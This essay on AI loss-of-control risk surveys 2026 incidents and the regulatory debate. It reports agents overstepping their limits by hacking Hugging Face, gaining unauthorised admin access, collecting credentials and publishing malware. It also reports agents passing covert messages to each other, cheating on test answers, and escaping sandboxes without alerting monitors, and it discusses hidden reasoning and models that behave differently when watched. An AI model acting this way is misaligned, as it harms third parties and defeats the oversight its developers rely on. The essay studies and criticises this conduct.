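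OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have had no internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, where they looked for solutions on other companies' systems. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

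The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

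OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. They did not need an alpha male's psychology to do this. Their behavior supports the argument from subgoals as it applies to resources. It does not support the part about survival, because OpenAI describes no agent that fought to stay switched on.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the attack either. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead. Another hesitated to run code there until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. But some agents refused to take part because they judged the hacking unethical, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. Since agents in the same tests made opposite choices, it is hard to say the models had any single aim of their own.

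OpenAI's staff missed several chances to intervene. One team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July security staff responded to an outage that the agents had caused. Their repairs happened to wipe the messages, but the staff didn't know what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents.

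OpenAI later found that the monitoring it already used on other work would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that a model running with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly take this as evidence that ordinary controls work. But the incident weakens their assumption that people will use those controls, since a leading AI company had left them off during a hacking test. The agents also used their capability to gain some power, by taking administrator access that nobody at OpenAI had given them.

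OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control. It paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

### Other incidents that summer

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, and they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. None of the models deliberately tried to escape.

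The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised this in all four of its runs but never stopped because of it. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. The newest model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

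Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,501. But Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it doesn't say in how many of them a model came across a real organisation. Once a model has found one, the chance that it attacks may be much higher.

Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own and considers these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That is reasonable for the models that believed they were in a simulation, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 carried on because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but in its detailed account Anthropic attributes that reasoning to only two of the four runs.

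*'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents. He is largely right about Anthropic's cases, because a contractor's environment was open by mistake. OpenAI's sandbox also leaked, but only after agents had found and combined previously unknown flaws. A leak explains how the agents got out, but not why some of them then attacked a company unconnected to the test.

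Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later case, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic had paused some of its training by early September, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

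On 16 September OpenAI published six further reports of worrying behaviour and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose such cases. Nine days later the company said that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents had used developers' keys they found to collect government data, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. No confidential data seems to have leaked. The evaluator Transluce also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

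Within hours OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* connects the pause to a different event on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

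OpenAI had become better at noticing incidents, since in July its security staff had taken more than a week to notice the break-in. It had not shown the same improvement in stopping the model. In August the company had said that after the most severe alerts, staff should pause a run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Either the September alert didn't count as that severe or the rule didn't work.

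Gebru and Bender's complaint about language applies well to the coverage of these events. Headlines said that models "went rogue", which blames the machine. The companies' own accounts also describe people who switched off safeguards, left an environment open by mistake, and failed to pass on a warning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues more generally that organisations may overstate how independent AI systems are and so hide the human decisions around them. But no person decided to attack Hugging Face, so a description that mentioned only the human decisions would also be misleading.

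### Deliberate attacks

People had been deliberately using the same abilities for at least a year. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in health care, and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made only a handful of important decisions. It closed the group's accounts and informed the victims.

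The spies had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally gave its own models a false account of their situation. The model had much the same weakness both times. It couldn't check what people told it about where it was and whom it was working for. So misuse and accidents are harder to separate in practice than in theory, and a model that could recognise a real target and stop would help against both.

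Misuse remains the better-documented danger. Criminals misusing AI have threatened to publish people's private data, whereas the OpenAI agents were trying to get answers to a test. Like many critics of the extinction warnings, Franzen (2026) writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he is more worried about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". OpenAI also ends its account of the July incident by warning that others may deliberately use such abilities as they spread.

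### Models that are harder to monitor

Investigators read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and learned that some had recognised their targets as real. Without this written reasoning, Opus 4.7's persistence would have looked like an honest mistake. *Monitorability* is how well developers can tell what a model is doing and why. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that it depends on evidence such as a system's actions and outputs.

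In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how this evidence might deteriorate. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

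In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If every other run counts as an attempt, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). A newer model, whose developer the institute did not name, did so in 32% of its attempts.

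The models were following orders, with their safeguards off, so these results measure ability. The report has no figures on how often models hide anything in ordinary use. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. Critics can reasonably say that a model that escapes when told to is obedient, but monitors exist to catch models that aren't, and the experiment shows how much one monitor would miss.

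Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, developers might need less monitoring just as they lose it, but they use monitoring to find out whether a model is safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "alignment is not solved" and treats that as the reason oversight matters so much. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, which makes good behaviour under observation weaker evidence that a model is safe.

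### Was this loss of control?

The table checks four of the cases against the definition of loss of control.

| Case | Did anyone intend the break-in or escape? | Did the AI act against its developer's wishes? | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hacking, 2025 | Yes, the hackers | Yes, though it did what its users wanted | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, once they understood what was happening |
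| Claude and three organisations, 2026 | No | Yes, though most runs rested on false information | They found out only after the runs had ended |
| OpenAI's research model, 20 September 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, by hand, after the automatic shutdown had failed |

Sceptics point to the last column, which shows that every time people understood what was happening, they regained control within hours or days. No agent is known to have resisted. The agents in the worst case were taking a hacking test, so they had already been told to attack computers and attacked the wrong ones. Altman himself said in September that nothing more severe than the Hugging Face incident had happened. The data theft was limited and did not raise the agents' test scores, and sceptics consider it very far from a machine ruling the world.

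The warners can answer that people control a system only if they can reliably stop it. OpenAI's repair on 5 July lasted three days, its automatic shutdown failed in September, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest case, which dated from April. When control depends on somebody noticing a problem, late detection weakens it. Warners since Turing have worried about machines much cleverer than people. These agents were far from superintelligent, yet they acted against their developers' wishes for weeks inside a company that employs many of the world's best AI engineers.

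The Hugging Face case was a temporary and limited loss of control, so the danger is not only theoretical. But it is weak evidence about extinction, because it doesn't show that an agent would keep resisting people who knew about it and were trying to stop it. LeCun and Pinker were wrong that a machine must have human ambitions before it seeks access nobody gave it, though they may still be right that good engineering can contain such machines.

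The case for the warnings would be much stronger if an agent kept running after its developers had found it and tried to shut it down, for instance by copying itself to computers they didn't control. A break-in during ordinary work would also be strong evidence. If an agent with all its safeguards on hacked a bank to finish a company's accounts, nobody could attribute the break-in to a hacking test.

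The sceptics' case would be strengthened most if containment held while models became far more capable. It would also be stronger if newer models stopped on their own when they met a real target. Anthropic's newest model did so once, but the company warns against concluding much from three isolated incidents. So far, the evidence from OpenAI's models weakens the sceptics' case. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra, with some safeguards off, made unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than two of its predecessors.

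A fall in reported incidents could mean that agents were behaving better or that monitors were catching less misbehavior. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how many runs each company had searched and how many planted test cases its monitors had missed.

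## Company heads who warn while they build

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have all warned about AI while building it, and so has Bill Gates, who was less directly involved. Their fears are much like those of Hawking, Russell and Hinton, but the executives have far more money at stake, so people are quicker to doubt them.

Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water. This is a warning about loss of control, because the demon turns on its summoner whatever he wanted it for. But Musk's image gives no reason to expect AI to behave like a demon. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the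 pause letter was published. He signed the letter, and a pause would have helped a newcomer catch up, whether or not that was why he signed.

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015 that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk, so he presumably meant loss of control, but he didn't describe what would go wrong. In the same session he talked about a digital assistant he was helping Microsoft build. By 2023 he called the risks real but manageable.

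Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In a 2025 television interview he distinguished the misuse of AI for harmful ends from the loss of control over systems that become too autonomous. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that in November 2026 he endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

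Amodei names more dangers than the others. According to Semafor, he warned in January 2026 that AI might seize power itself, autocratic states might use it for repression, and individuals might use it to make biological weapons. The first is loss of control and the other two are misuse, though lasting repression would also concentrate power. In September he listed loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

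Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down that month both concerned loss of control. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which is how Good's intelligence explosion would start. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike most of the warnings, this forecast has a date, but if no swarm tries, it will be hard to check whether one could have succeeded.

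In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed, like the odds in a dice roll, but depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and safeguard their models. His argument is plausible, but one would also expect it from the head of a company that markets itself as careful.

### An advertisement, a burden on rivals or an alibi

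A company that warns its product is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Investors are the most likely audience for such advertising, since a technology that could seize the internet sounds like a valuable investment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial share sale on record.

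The warnings work less well as advertising to customers. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants one that stays within its permissions, and Amodei had admitted that Anthropic's models had also attacked systems they shouldn't have. Politicians were not won over either. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was coming to see the current AI leaders as "a monumental political liability". Predicting that AI will be immensely powerful makes the product look good, but it is hard to see what OpenAI gained by publishing that its staff had noticed the agents' messages in May and failed to stop them.

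Critics also accuse executives of warning of danger to bring about rules that smaller rivals can't afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also thought such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

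The arithmetic supports him. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at more than $11.5 billion. An audit costing $10 million would take less than 0.1% of that, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million a quarter. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. An exemption wide enough to satisfy Sacks might therefore cover some of the models that Russell fears most.

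Some people who favor regulation also distrust the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business has no need to capture the rules because it created them. Both complaints are about who drafts the law, so Congress could answer them by having someone else draft it.

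A coordinated slowdown could also protect the leading companies, even if no one had to undergo an audit. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but if every company slows down equally, the leaders keep their lead, so a company that asks for a general slowdown isn't necessarily offering to give anything up.

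The remaining accusation is that warnings give executives an excuse, because after a disaster they could say that they told everyone and the government failed to act. In September, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported Sacks's reply that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down.

A warning is a poor defense in court, though it would probably work better with voters. Companies often defend themselves by saying that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but a company can hardly say that if its chief executive has described the harm in a published essay. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have obeyed every AI law, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

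### What OpenAI lobbied for

The best evidence for the charge of self-interest is OpenAI's response to specific rules that legislators proposed. In May 2023 Altman asked US senators to license powerful models. The next month, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. In a paper it sent them in 2022, the company argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

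That argument makes sense if the only danger is misuse. But if a model might escape its developers' control, the model itself is dangerous, whatever its customers do with it. Altman raised that possibility with the senators when he suggested testing whether models could copy themselves. In OpenAI's defence, GPT-3 was far too weak to escape and Altman was talking about later systems, but the law was going to apply to those systems as well.

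In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to write safety plans for their largest models and to be able to shut those models down. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company xAI. The governor vetoed it.

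The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared most start-ups. Even if OpenAI wanted rules that would hold back small rivals, this exemption gave it no obvious reason to oppose the bill. Its opposition is consistent with a preference for not being regulated. A national law would be simpler to follow than fifty state laws, and Altman had asked for one in 2023, but two years after the veto the companies were still asking Congress to pass one.

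In April 2026 OpenAI also faced criticism that one of its policy papers amounted to "regulatory nihilism", meaning that the company wanted hardly any binding rules. Sacks accuses Amodei's company of nearly the opposite, wanting so many rules that only the largest companies could comply. Both criticisms could be fair, because they concern different companies. But "regulatory nihilism" is an opinion about a document, and the lobbying in Brussels and California is stronger evidence.

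### Warnings from people with less to gain

Musk and Amodei, like Altman, feared AI before they had AI products to sell. A year before he co-founded OpenAI, Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

But the fear has since been useful to all three. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because of it. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. A reputation for worrying about safety therefore helps the company hire, even if the worry is entirely sincere.

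Hawking had no AI product to sell, and Hinton had left Google. Russell's research centre depends on grants for AI safety, so he benefits when people take the subject seriously, but this is a small interest compared with an executive's shares. These three make many of the same arguments as the company heads, which would be odd if all the warnings were marketing.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, writes that Coxon had reportedly worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution, and argued that decisions about safety should not be made only inside them. Bloomberg's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) describes the message as the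 latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry. Coxon was warning about loss of control, since the danger from systems that improve themselves doesn't depend on a malicious user.

Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". It came just before the companies called for a slowdown, but timing alone can't show that they arranged it. A company staging a publicity stunt would also be unlikely to choose one in which its own researcher calls it reckless. Messages between Coxon and Anthropic's managers could settle the question.

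A claim that serves the speaker can still be true, but the speaker's interest makes it weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. An executive would warn of a real danger 90% of the time, but would also warn of an imaginary one 60% of the time for publicity. The executive's warning should then raise the reader's estimate to about 14%. If a scientist with nothing to sell would warn of a real danger just as often, but of an imaginary one only 30% of the time, the same warning from the scientist should raise the estimate to 25%.

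These figures are invented, but the pattern holds generally. An executive's interest in giving a warning makes it weaker evidence of danger, but doesn't make it evidence of safety. The warning has no value as evidence only if the executive would be just as likely to give it if the danger weren't real.

### If we stop, someone worse will win

People often ask executives who warn of catastrophe why they keep building AI. Amodei answers that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

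Altman made a similar argument in private before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

The history since then is a good reason to distrust the argument. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they worried about Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more careful company, and Musk later started xAI. Each new company was supposed to be safer than the ones before it, but it also increased the competition among them.

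A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses made-up numbers to illustrate Anthropic's side of the argument. The commenter reasons that if there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when somebody else does, it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

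But Anthropic could stay in the race and still lose. If it has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall chance that things go well is about 67% (⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 60%). That is about 7 percentage points better than the 60% if it drops out, compared with 20 points if it were certain to win. Its presence also pushes other companies to hurry, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If that haste lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than about 7 points, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race, even if it is the most careful company.

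Amodei would reply that Anthropic also makes its rivals safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes this but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gains in safety don't justify also racing to build AI. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can improve others' practices without being in the lead, though it has less influence. The argument depends on whether Anthropic does more to make its rivals careful or to speed them up, which nobody has measured.

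Sacks is partly right about permission, since a company can slow down by itself whenever it likes. But companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. TechSpot reports that Altman's backing for Amodei's call in September helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

The argument from competition also proves less than companies sometimes want it to. It may justify staying near the front, but not going as fast as possible. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company in that position would fall behind if it stopped for two years, but it can give up several weeks.

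### Telling sincerity from marketing

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A company gives up very little by endorsing a slowdown when nobody has to go first. A company that slows down alone is more convincing, because it accepts a delay that its rivals don't.

In August, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. 刘 reports that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some investors were already disappointed. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, well behind Anthropic's, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. TechSpot reports that when OpenAI paused again in September, it decided to start a new training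 run instead of resuming training of the model that had escaped, which means discarding work it had already paid for.

There are reasons to discount these pauses. OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, so carrying on as before might have hurt it more than pausing. It was also short of computing power, and chips that aren't training a model can serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. 刘 also quotes users who suspected marketing, or who feared that laboratories would learn to blame safety when a training run had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from a failed run.

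Anthropic's delay is more impressive in one respect, because Amodei says no incident forced it. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety work. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival.

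But the delay didn't affect any model already on sale, and Amodei announced it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to put off buyers in the initial sale. Another commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, Anthropic would have given up almost nothing by pausing. Outside evaluators could check this by looking at the original training schedule and at how the company used its chips in December. Anthropic has begun to give such evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which is some evidence that it expects to pass the inspection.

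Insiders can also show whether executives say the same things in private as in public. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. If the public warnings were only marketing, one would expect employees to be less worried than the warnings suggest. Altman's 2015 email also matches what he said publicly that year. OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act suggests inconsistency, since the company asked for lighter rules in Brussels shortly before asking for strict oversight in Washington.

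Support for a law that would bind the speaker's own company is the hardest sign of sincerity to fake for long. Amodei says that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and in 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to block state regulation without replacing it with a federal law. Both positions expose his company, Anthropic, to more rules. Mowshowitz is still cautious about Anthropic's record, writing that it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts its own interests.

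Supporting regulation in general is easy, because a general principle has no fines or deadlines. That support is tested when legislators have written a bill and the companies' lobbyists start asking for changes. OpenAI did badly on that test in California in 2024. If Congress takes up a bill with limits on training, the amendments Anthropic and OpenAI request will be better evidence of what their leaders believe than another essay would be.

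## What the warners asked governments to do

In 2014 Hawking, Russell and Wilczek asked only for research, but all three later wanted governments to act as well. Hawking made the largest and vaguest suggestion. He told *The Times* of London in March 2017 that evolution had made people aggressive, and that with modern technology this aggression could destroy everyone in a nuclear or biological war. He said people needed to recognise such threats sooner and that this might mean "some form of world government", but added that it might become a tyranny.

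The harm he described comes from people attacking one another, so his remedy mainly addresses misuse, although some newspapers treated this as a remark about AI. A world government could also stop countries from racing to build a machine that nobody can control. But it would need the power to overrule every state and company with enough computers to build one, so whoever ran it would hold more concentrated power than anyone in history. Wilczek's ideas, such as civilian review of military AI programmes, were more modest, and he described them just as briefly.

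### Recalls and drug trials

Russell gave US senators four proposals for AI legislation in July 2023. People would have a right to know whether they were talking to a machine. No algorithm would be allowed to decide to kill a person. A kill switch would have to shut down any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Regulators would remove from the market any system that broke the rules, whether by defaming someone or by helping a terrorist make a biological weapon.

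Russell uses the term "red lines" for limits on specific behavior, such as a ban on AI systems copying themselves. A regulator can impose such a ban without first defining "safe" in general, which Russell admits is hard. Before release, the developer would have to show that its system would not cross the lines. Russell expected companies to object that this was too difficult, and told senators that this was no excuse.

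Ordinary testing provides only weak proof, though. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without crossing a line. If it crossed the line once in every 1,000 runs, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But a chatbot that handles ten million requests a day could still cross the line almost 10,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found that this isn't always true. Russell would prefer systems designed so that people can prove how they will behave, but nobody can do that for today's chatbots.

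OpenAI's agents crossed one of Russell's red lines in July 2026 by breaking into Hugging Face. The kill switch he proposed would have had to operate then, but OpenAI's staff didn't find out about the break-in for nine days. A recall would not have helped either, because the company was still testing the models.

Hinton's comparison with drugs has the same gap. He wants AI companies to face independent tests, much as a drug company has to run trials and convince a regulator that a new medicine is safe before selling it. This would work well against many forms of misuse, since a criminal usually can't use a model until its developer releases it. It would do less against loss of control. Unlike an unsold drug, an AI agent can do harm before release, for example by attacking another company from inside the laboratory.

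### Altman's licences and inspectors

Altman's requests have changed more than Russell's or Hinton's. In May 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also asked for safety standards and audits by independent experts.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect the most advanced AI projects, which it could find more easily by tracking computing power and energy use. It would also require audits and restrict how companies used their systems. Before Altman's 2026 proposal for limits, the essay had already suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. It also warned against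 applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar", as quoted by The Decoder.

Two years later Altman sounded very different. At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how much a heavy-handed prior-approval system like Europe's would harm America's chances in the AI race. Altman said it would be "disastrous". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published that November, said that almost all uses of AI at about today's level should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and that developers should not have to follow fifty different sets of state rules.

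In February 2026, at a summit in India, Altman again suggested an international body like the nuclear agency. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, Constantin reports.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Altman had wanted to spare weaker systems since 2023, and it is consistent to want strict rules above a threshold and hardly any below it. But OpenAI released much stronger models between 2023 and 2025, and it still described the systems that needed special rules as future ones. If the threshold always stays slightly above OpenAI's current products, the rules will never restrict the company.

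### A limit on how clever AI may become

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on 30 November 2026 under which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds. At each one, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it built anything more capable. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could be relaxed as safety methods improved or as people became more capable. The proposal could restrict OpenAI, depending on where the first threshold is.

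This is aimed mainly at loss of control and, unlike a drug licence, would apply even to models that no customer ever uses. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on how well models can be monitored.

Developers currently rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. They try not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives three reasons why Jakub Pachocki thinks this method is failing. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that the company has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

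If Pachocki is right, companies might reach the first limit soon. But monitorability is a matter of degree. The monitor in the AI Security Institute's sandbox experiment caught some escapes and missed others. So somebody would have to decide what share of escapes a monitor may miss.

### Measuring intelligence by prediction

Thresholds also need a measure of capability that different companies can share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting what comes next in a text. Models learn to make these predictions during pretraining.

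Suppose a text continues with the words "the kettle has boiled", and before seeing each word a model gives it a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these together gives 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, because there are four words, and that is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gives every word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. For a text of *n* words, the formula is:

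perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Better prediction also allows better compression. A computer could store the text at about 2 bits per word using the first model and 1 bit per word using the second. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

A lower perplexity means a stronger model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Companies might agree, for example, not to build a model that scores below 2.5 on a certain text without first proving that people can monitor it. They could still freely build models that score 2.5 or higher.

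Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the usual measure in AI laws. If a company finds a training method that needs half as many calculations, it can build a stronger model without exceeding a limit on computing power, but the improvement would still show in the model's perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR, who calls perplexity a natural measure on which to base limits.

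But perplexity measures only the results of pretraining. Developers then train a model further, for example to follow instructions and reason through problems, which can make it far more useful. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was much more capable. If governments had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, they would hardly have delayed GPT-5.2.

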